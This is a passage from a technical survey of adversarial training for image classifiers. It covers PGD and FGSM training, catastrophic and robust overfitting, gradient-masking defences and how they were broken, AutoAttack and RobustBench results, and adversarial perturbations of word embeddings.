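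PGD also departs from the theorem's assumptions because it finds only local maxima. Madry et al. replied that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region $\mathcal{S}'$ in which the local maximum is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the worst loss within $\mathcal{S}'$. This is a weaker justification, since the loss elsewhere in the box may rise, and the region changes with every run of PGD. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) concede that the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD finds only local maxima, but note that the method works well in practice.

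Ties cause a further problem, even for smooth networks and a perfect attack. Suppose two perturbations share the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. If the loop finds the first perturbation, it might change the weights by $(-0.1,-0.2)$. This lowers the loss under the first perturbation by 0.5 but raises the loss under the second by 0.3, so the worst loss rises.

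Mądry and colleagues stated that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst loss. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it, and when maximisers tie, both steps can raise it. Latorre and co-workers pointed out the flaw in 2023, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), and proposed combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the example, the average gradient is $(1,0)$, and a step against it lowers both losses. Exact ties are probably rare, but PGD finds many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and a weight update of ordinary size can change which is highest.

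The better argument for the loop is empirical. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, this loss was measured only on the attacked images PGD found. If the loop uses a weaker attack, the training loss can fall without the network becoming robust.

### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM is such an attack. Madry and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at a budget of 8/255.

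| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| On FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The FGSM-trained network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, even though an attack should make images harder to classify. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had seen the same effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image carries information about that label. A network trained on such patterns can learn to infer the label from them.

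They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images. When they used a one-step attack that did not need the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones. They therefore advised against using FGSM to measure robustness.

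Training can also lower the FGSM loss by changing the gradient at the clean image, so that the full-size step lands at a point where the loss is low. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the FGSM step slightly lowered the loss, although another point in the same square raised it by 1.3. A network with a loss surface like that would appear robust when tested with FGSM but remain vulnerable to PGD, an effect called gradient masking. A small budget limits this effect because the loss is often close to linear across the whole box. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then reaches nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

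### Network capacity

Training on stronger attacks works only if the network is large enough. Madry and colleagues began with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, they gave the same answer for every image.

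The cross-entropy loss helps explain this outcome. A network that always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on every image, whatever the attacker does. A network that classifies clean digits well, but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 under attack, has a worst-case loss of 4.6. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below 4.6 while still classifying digits, PGD training favours the constant answer.

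Robust classification needs more capacity because the network must give the same label throughout the box around each image. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the boxes around them, and separating the boxes then requires a more complicated boundary.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the network's layers ten times wider. Clean accuracy after PGD training rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. With ordinary training, clean accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.2%, so the clean accuracy lost to PGD training shrank from 13.3 to 7.9 percentage points. The wide network trained with FGSM still had no robustness to PGD, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

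### The cost of an update

Each gradient computation takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the slopes. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per weight update, while PGD training with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ pairs. With the settings of Mądry and colleagues, that is eight pairs for CIFAR-10 and 41 for MNIST.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that ordinary training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes, while PGD training with seven steps took 5,418 minutes. Two earlier groups used 53 and 128 graphics processors to train on attacked ImageNet images.

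Shafahi and colleagues proposed a faster scheme, in which one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the weights and the input. They use both at once, changing the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. Each visit to a batch then provides only one attack step, so they repeat the batch $m$ times in a row and divide the number of epochs by $m$. The perturbation carries over to the next batch as its starting point. The total number of updates, and so the amount of computation, stays about the same as in ordinary training, although each attack step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

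With eight repeats ($m = 8$), their CIFAR-10 network reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 785 minutes of training. The network trained with seven-step PGD reached 87.25% and 45.84%, respectively. With only two repeats, accuracy under attack fell to 33.92%. On ImageNet, two days of training on four processors produced a network with 40% accuracy under PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that this scheme worked mainly because the perturbation did not start at zero. They returned to plain FGSM training and added a random start, with each update taking two forward-backward passes. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks against 50-step PGD with ten restarts and perturbations of up to 8/255.

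| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues also borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training, such as a learning rate that rises and then falls and arithmetic with fewer digits. Together these changes produced a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. In their own tests, PGD training with the same techniques reached 50.69%, almost five points more than the best FGSM version, although they concluded that their method was as effective. PGD training took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for the networks in the table.

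Using fewer attack steps does not reduce memory use, which is a problem for large pretrained networks. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights of one such network received 67.7% of the total gradient during PGD training. Setting those weights to zero in the trained network reduced its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%. Training only the high-gradient weights matched or came close to the robustness of training all of them. This reduces the memory needed to store gradients but not the amount of computation, because the backward pass still computes every gradient.

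### Catastrophic overfitting

The two networks with 0.00% in the table had been robust earlier in training. When Wong and colleagues stopped training before the collapse, the network with the zero start had 38.86% accuracy under PGD and the one with the oversized step had 40.38%. They called this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. The collapse doesn't show up in the training loss, because the network still resists the one-step attack used in training.

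Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that a random start only postpones the problem. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. They argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes FGSM's straight-line approximation more accurate, and not by making the attacks more varied.

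The step size matters so much because it affects the length of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$. If a pixel instead starts at a random point within the budget, moves by $\epsilon$ and is clipped to the budget, it often ends short of the edge, and the whole perturbation has about 82% of the FGSM length. A step of $1.25\epsilon$ gives about 89%. A step of $2\epsilon$, the setting that collapsed, takes every pixel to the edge wherever it started, so the perturbation has the full FGSM length.

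Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *SORA* (2026) surveys methods that add more noise, penalise abnormal adversarial examples, or choose a step size for each image. To compare them fairly, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network with more than twenty methods. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Seconds |
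|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

Pan, Yao and two others developed LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training. It came within half a point of the best PGD result in just over a third of the time. Plain FGSM training scored above 0% only because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that had done best under PGD on held-out images. The random-start results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

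Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeatedly saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network as it collapsed. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack's direction agreed closely with PGD's before the collapse but was unrelated to it by the end. A three-step PGD attack did not detect the collapse, and robust accuracy measured with it rose to 86%.

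Pan also tracked a running average of the weights, $\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$, updated after every batch. The network with these averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the event. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. Because the training loss barely changes along this path, gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow back to the averaged weights.

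Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. He applied it to a one-step method with penalties that keep the logits for clean and attacked images close together. This method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four runs with them. With resets, its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with averaged weights, and training took about half as long.

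The evidence for the reset is still limited. Only one of the four runs triggered it, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset's timing also matters. Raising the threshold from eight to ten points in that run reduced its final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because its running average eventually drifts too.

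Another account treats the collapse as a kind of backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns to a trigger pattern in its training images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) classes both the collapse and backdoors as trigger overfitting. This account fits well with label leaking, where the network learns to predict the label from the FGSM pattern itself. It is also compatible with Pan's findings, which concern how the weights move rather than what the network responds to.

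### Robust overfitting

Networks trained with PGD can gradually lose robustness as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, the problem is rare and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

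The same decline occurred on every image collection they tried. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Changing the learning rate more gradually made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and lowered the peak. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy still declined afterwards.

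The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training where the network performed best. Choosing that point on the test images would bias the test result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it instead. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the weights chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the weights that did best on the test set.

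This simple change cast doubt on much of the progress reported since 2017. TRADES, a later method that balances clean and robust losses, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same network design under the same kind of attack, although Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set. The published TRADES result also relied on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

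Standard remedies for overfitting worked less well. At the end of training, the smaller network had 44.8% robust accuracy with a penalty on large weights, 51.2% with a random patch of each training image blanked out, and 50.9% with pairs of images and their labels blended. Rice and colleagues found that it helped more to add 500,000 training images, which another group had labelled with an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy then varied sharply from epoch to epoch and averaged 52.9% at the end, but it reached 59.8% in the best epoch. Later groups used synthetic images for the same purpose.

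Weight averaging, using the running average that Pan tracked, also helps. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100. They selected the best version of each network, so averaging seems to improve robustness beyond what early stopping achieves. Averaging also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points. Their description of the set-up is inconsistent, because they write that they averaged the weights for every method but list PGD training with and without averaging.

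Robey reports that robust overfitting disappears in a version of adversarial training where the attacker and the defender optimise different objectives. If so, the shared loss in the min-max formulation may be part of the cause. Most explanations focus on the training images instead. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists leading suspected causes that include memorising images the network cannot classify robustly and sharp peaks and valleys in the loss.

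Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the memorisation idea. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks had misclassified them during training. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy under attack began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and to fall on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change. The effect grew with the perturbation budget.

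Attacks increase the influence of hard images on the weights, as the example of a linear classifier shows. With two labels and a logistic loss, an image affects the weight update roughly in proportion to $1-\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the classifier's score for the correct label and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the attack lowers every score by 0.8. This factor rises from 0.27 to 0.45 for a hard image with a score of 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.015 for an easy image with a score of 5. The attacked hard images therefore strongly influence the weights, even if they are unusual or mislabelled and teach the network little about other images.

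Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images from training improved robustness, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. But they had no practical way to work out how many to remove, so they kept all the images and softened the labels, training the network to be less certain about harder images.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both kinds of overfitting to the loss of features that are useful for several classes, as wheels are for both cars and trucks. In this account, the network loses these features gradually during robust overfitting and almost completely during catastrophic overfitting. The measurements show that the features and the robustness disappear together, so the loss of features could be a result of memorising individual images rather than a separate cause.

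## How much robustness PGD training gives, from 2017 to 2026

### The original tests

Mądry and colleagues tested their best MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with white-box attacks and with transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on another network. The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks at the perturbation limits used in training, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

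| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD transferred from a second PGD-trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest MNIST attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, and the strongest CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps. With ordinary training, the MNIST network reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM. PGD training lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points and raised its accuracy under FGSM by about 89 points. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the test images under 20-step PGD, a result Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

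Transfer attacks did much less damage, especially when the attacker prepared them on a network trained without PGD. PGD examples from an ordinary wide network lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network only to 86.0%, while examples from a second PGD-trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. The same seven-step attack with full access lowered it to 50.0%, so keeping the weights secret preserved about 14 points of accuracy against an attacker who knew the training method. Secrecy did not protect an ordinary wide network, which had 0.0% accuracy on PGD examples from an independently trained copy.

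Mądry and colleagues also varied the attacker's budget. Accuracy stayed the same or rose at budgets below the training value, but on MNIST it dropped sharply just above 0.3. The network's first layer may explain the drop. It used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so each computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ for one pixel at a time. This output is zero until the pixel's brightness $x$ passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.35, for example, adding 0.3 to a black pixel leaves the output at zero, but adding 0.4 does not. Thresholds work well on MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs span the full range of brightness, which probably explains part of the gap between the two columns of the table. But when Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand and left out the PGD training,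 PGD still fooled it on every test image.

The MNIST network also seemed to resist attacks measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, although it was trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It kept quite good accuracy even at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. But PGD may have missed stronger attacks because of the network's thresholds. A budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 black pixels fully white, since $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, and a white pixel passes any threshold. The filter is flat below its threshold, so PGD gets no gradient from a black pixel and may never brighten it, even when that would help the attack. This would also explain why Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did better than PGD on this network.

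### Defences that hid their gradients

Many other defences of the period appeared robust almost entirely because of gradient masking, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the budgets their designers had set.

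Some of these defences passed the image through a step that has no useful slope. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they computed the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Because a rounded pixel is close to the original, the simplest approximation returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. They called the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

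Such a defence can even make adversarial training less effective, as happened with thermometer encoding. This method replaces each pixel by a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with PGD-style training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. BPDA lowered this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for PGD training without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to withstand a stronger one. The designers' own results had already suggested that their attack was weak, because examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy further, to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

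Other defences added randomness, so that the gradient changed every time the attacker computed it. One defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and thought an attack covering many more random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over random draws, which works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

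The PixelDefend defence purifies each image with a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like. The added model makes the computation so deep that gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control during backpropagation. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as PGD training, but BPDA reduced this to 9%.

PGD training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its published accuracy, and noted that Mądry's group had already run every check they recommended. They listed five signs of masking:

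- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise. The signs can also appear in a network that has no defence. The ordinary wide network of Mądry and colleagues showed the second sign, keeping 4.1% accuracy under white-box PGD with seven steps but 0.0% under the transferred version.

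### What AutoAttack tests

BPDA and gradient averaging work well, but someone has to adapt them to each new defence. Croce and Hein wanted a fixed test that anyone could run without choosing settings. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on every test image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are the versions of Auto-PGD described earlier, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using the DLR loss to target nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, then checks whether it fits the budget. The fourth is Square Attack.

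Different attacks can succeed on different images, so running all four can lower accuracy further than any one alone. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB failed on every image, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.44%, and all four together lowered it to 18.50%.

AutoAttack changed the ranking of defences. In 2019 one group reported a network with 66.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 20 points above the network from Mądry's group, but AutoAttack reduced that figure to 26.93%. Eight of the 49 networks that Croce and Hein tested fell more than 30 points below their reported robust accuracy. The network from Mądry's group fell only three points, and the most robust networks in the comparison all used variants of PGD training.

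Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, since a defence may still contain a step that blocks all four of its attacks. The clearest recent case is MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations from the internal signals of an already trained network. The best MeanSparse network has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowers this to 73.10%, slightly less than the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

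### Gains since 2017

In the April 2026 standings, the network from Mądry's group ranks 79th of 98, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. An ordinary network has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. Several defences near the bottom have clean accuracy above 90% but robust accuracy below 2%. The leader, from 2024, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy has therefore risen by almost 30 points since the original network, and clean accuracy has also risen.

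Better training procedures account for roughly half of the rise. The best listed network trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set has 58.09% robust accuracy. Some of the improvement needs no new method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that plain adversarial training of a network with the same design as the original gave 48.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points more than the original, with about the same clean accuracy.

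Most of the remaining gain came with more training images. The four networks below have the same design, with about 267 million weights.

| Year | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |

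The first two rows come from the same project, so they give the fairest measure of the gain from extra images, which is nearly nine points. Network size contributed less, since a network about one seventh as large, which the project also trained on extra images, reached 62.76%, three points below the large one. Extra images presumably help because they counter robust overfitting.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) produced the last row in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Wang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model that made more realistic images, and improved on the previous best result achieved without outside images by 4.58 points. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 8.03 points, to 42.67%. Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating images. *Expanding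 the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found consistent improvements from training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representation of each image.

The leaderboard has not changed since 2024. *VanillaBench*, a comparison from July 2026, counted the same 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on it, none published after 2024. A higher figure has appeared elsewhere, in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Wang replaced the last layer of the leading network with one that compares each image's features with typical features for each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. But Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients, and measured both robust figures with Square Attack and a purpose-built set of attacks on substitute networks. Given what happened with MeanSparse, the gain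 of about two points needs confirmation from other researchers' attacks.

### How far scaling can go

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks to test how much robustness computing power alone could add. They varied the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and whether training included a million synthetic images. The best accuracy under AutoAttack grew roughly as computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would lift a network from 60% to 61.4%. Synthetic images, the loss and network size were the best predictors of robustness. The supply of synthetic images was fixed, though, so the estimate mostly describes the effect of adding computation without adding data.

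Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let both grow. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the realism of the images by using three generators and different numbers of generation steps. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so that a larger data set always meant new pictures. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which has the form

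$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $L$ is a test loss that mixes performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Less realistic images raise $B$ and $E$.

The formulas showed that earlier groups had trained networks that were too large on too few images. As computation increases, $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and gained about one point, reaching 71.59%. With more computation and 300 million distinct synthetic images, they trained the network that now leads RobustBench.

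The same formulas predict that progress will slow and then stop. With perfectly realistic images, the estimated loss is 0.53 after $10^{25}$ operations and 0.48 after unlimited computation. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance, which the researchers also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations. This is nearly a billion times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the best processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years.

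The near-term predictions were accurate. The fitted formula closely matched the losses on two sets of images not used to fit it, and the recommended settings produced better networks. The predicted plateau is much less certain, because it comes from extending the curve far beyond any training run and assumes that the type of network and the training method stay the same. A more efficient method would change the curve.

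### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the plateau reflected a fault in the test as well as the limits of the networks. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. If the people would have recognised all the other images, as the team assumed, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

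An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, no object was clear.

The often-quoted figure of a tenth is the average human error, while the 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The attack caused only part of this human error. Participants' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The sample was also very small, with three people from one research team.

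Still, the study shows that a perfect score at 8/255 would be a bad sign, because the network would have to keep labelling pictures "horse" after people no longer see a horse in them. A sensible ceiling for the benchmark is between 90% and 93%, so the best network is 16 to 19 points short. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed dropping the invalid images, which raises their network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But they searched for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified, so the correction could only raise its score. Another network would also have a different set of invalid images, because AutoAttack tailors its changes to the network under attack. Earlier research had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The problem therefore grows as networks become more robust, but it hardly affects the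 comparison between PGD training and the defences that collapsed.

### Other norms and other attacks

All of these CIFAR-10 scores assume an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255 and do nothing else. RobustBench keeps a separate list for $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5, where Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% with a network trained for that norm. Each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't. For example, an $\ell_2$ attacker can use the whole budget of 0.5 on one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and change it by 128/255, which is sixteen times the largest change used in $\ell_\infty$ training.

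Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on $\ell_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes this as overfitting to one type of perturbation. To address this limitation, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in several norms and trained on the most harmful result in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Their networks resisted several attacks at once but were less robust to each one than networks trained for it alone, and the computation needed for training grew in proportion to the number of attack types. On MNIST, training against several norms also led to gradient masking.

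Researchers measure this wider robustness by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. It cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single attack, and it is lower whenever different attacks succeed on different images. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks at two sets of budgets, where the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The result came from combining an existing multi-norm method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

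A single network can also be trained for several budgets in one norm. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws each training budget at random from a list, with extra weight on zero, the budget for clean images. With eight non-zero budgets and a weight of eight on zero, half the draws would be clean.

Many harmless-looking changes do not fit any of these norms well. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack and tested them on a dozen, including colour shifts, elastic distortions, artificial snow and JPEG compression. They assume new attacks will appear and update the network as each one does. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark from Dai's group, which tested 16 defended networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each.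 When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even though average robustness across attacks had improved.

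## Adversarial and virtual adversarial training on word embeddings

Miyato and colleagues used the one-step method of 2014 to regularise text models rather than to defend them against attacks. To apply it to text, they had to decide which numbers to change.

### Why the method perturbs embeddings

A small change to a one-hot vector does not produce a similar word. The code released for the method, Google's *research/adversarial_text/graphs.py* (2017), has a default vocabulary of 86,934 entries, so the one-hot vector for "good" holds a single 1 and 86,933 zeros. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 would move every entry up or down by 0.1, mixing a small positive or negative amount of every other word into the vector.

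A smaller budget doesn't help, because any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in $\ell_2$ distance, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "carburettor". A budget below $\sqrt{2}$ therefore doesn't allow a word to be replaced by any other, while a budget of $\sqrt{2}$ allows it to be replaced by every other word in the vocabulary.

The embedding matrix $V$ has one row for each word, and the network first multiplies a word's one-hot vector by $V$ to select that word's row. Miyato and colleagues add the perturbation to this selected row, the word's embedding, which has 256 numbers for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. The perturbation does not change $V$, so two occurrences of "good" in one review can receive different perturbations.

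### The classifier

The main part of the network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a document one word at a time and carries forward a vector of 1,024 numbers that depends on the words so far. After an end-of-document marker, the LSTM's output goes through a small layer of ReLU units (30 for film reviews) and then a final layer that gives each label a probability. A bidirectional version adds a second LSTM that runs from the last word to the first.

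Before training the classifier, Miyato and colleagues trained a language model, a network that predicts each word from the words before it. This training needs no labels, so they could use all the documents, which for IMDB meant 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews. They then initialised the classifier with the language model's embeddings and LSTM weights, following a 2015 paper by Dai and Le.

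On a conference poster, Miyato and colleagues argued that this pretraining matters for the perturbations too, because a shift in a pretrained embedding can be interpreted as a shift in "semantics". With random starting values, words with nearby embeddings would have nothing in common. But the interpretation is fairly loose, because a language model gives similar embeddings to words that fit the same contexts, and "good" and "bad" share many contexts.

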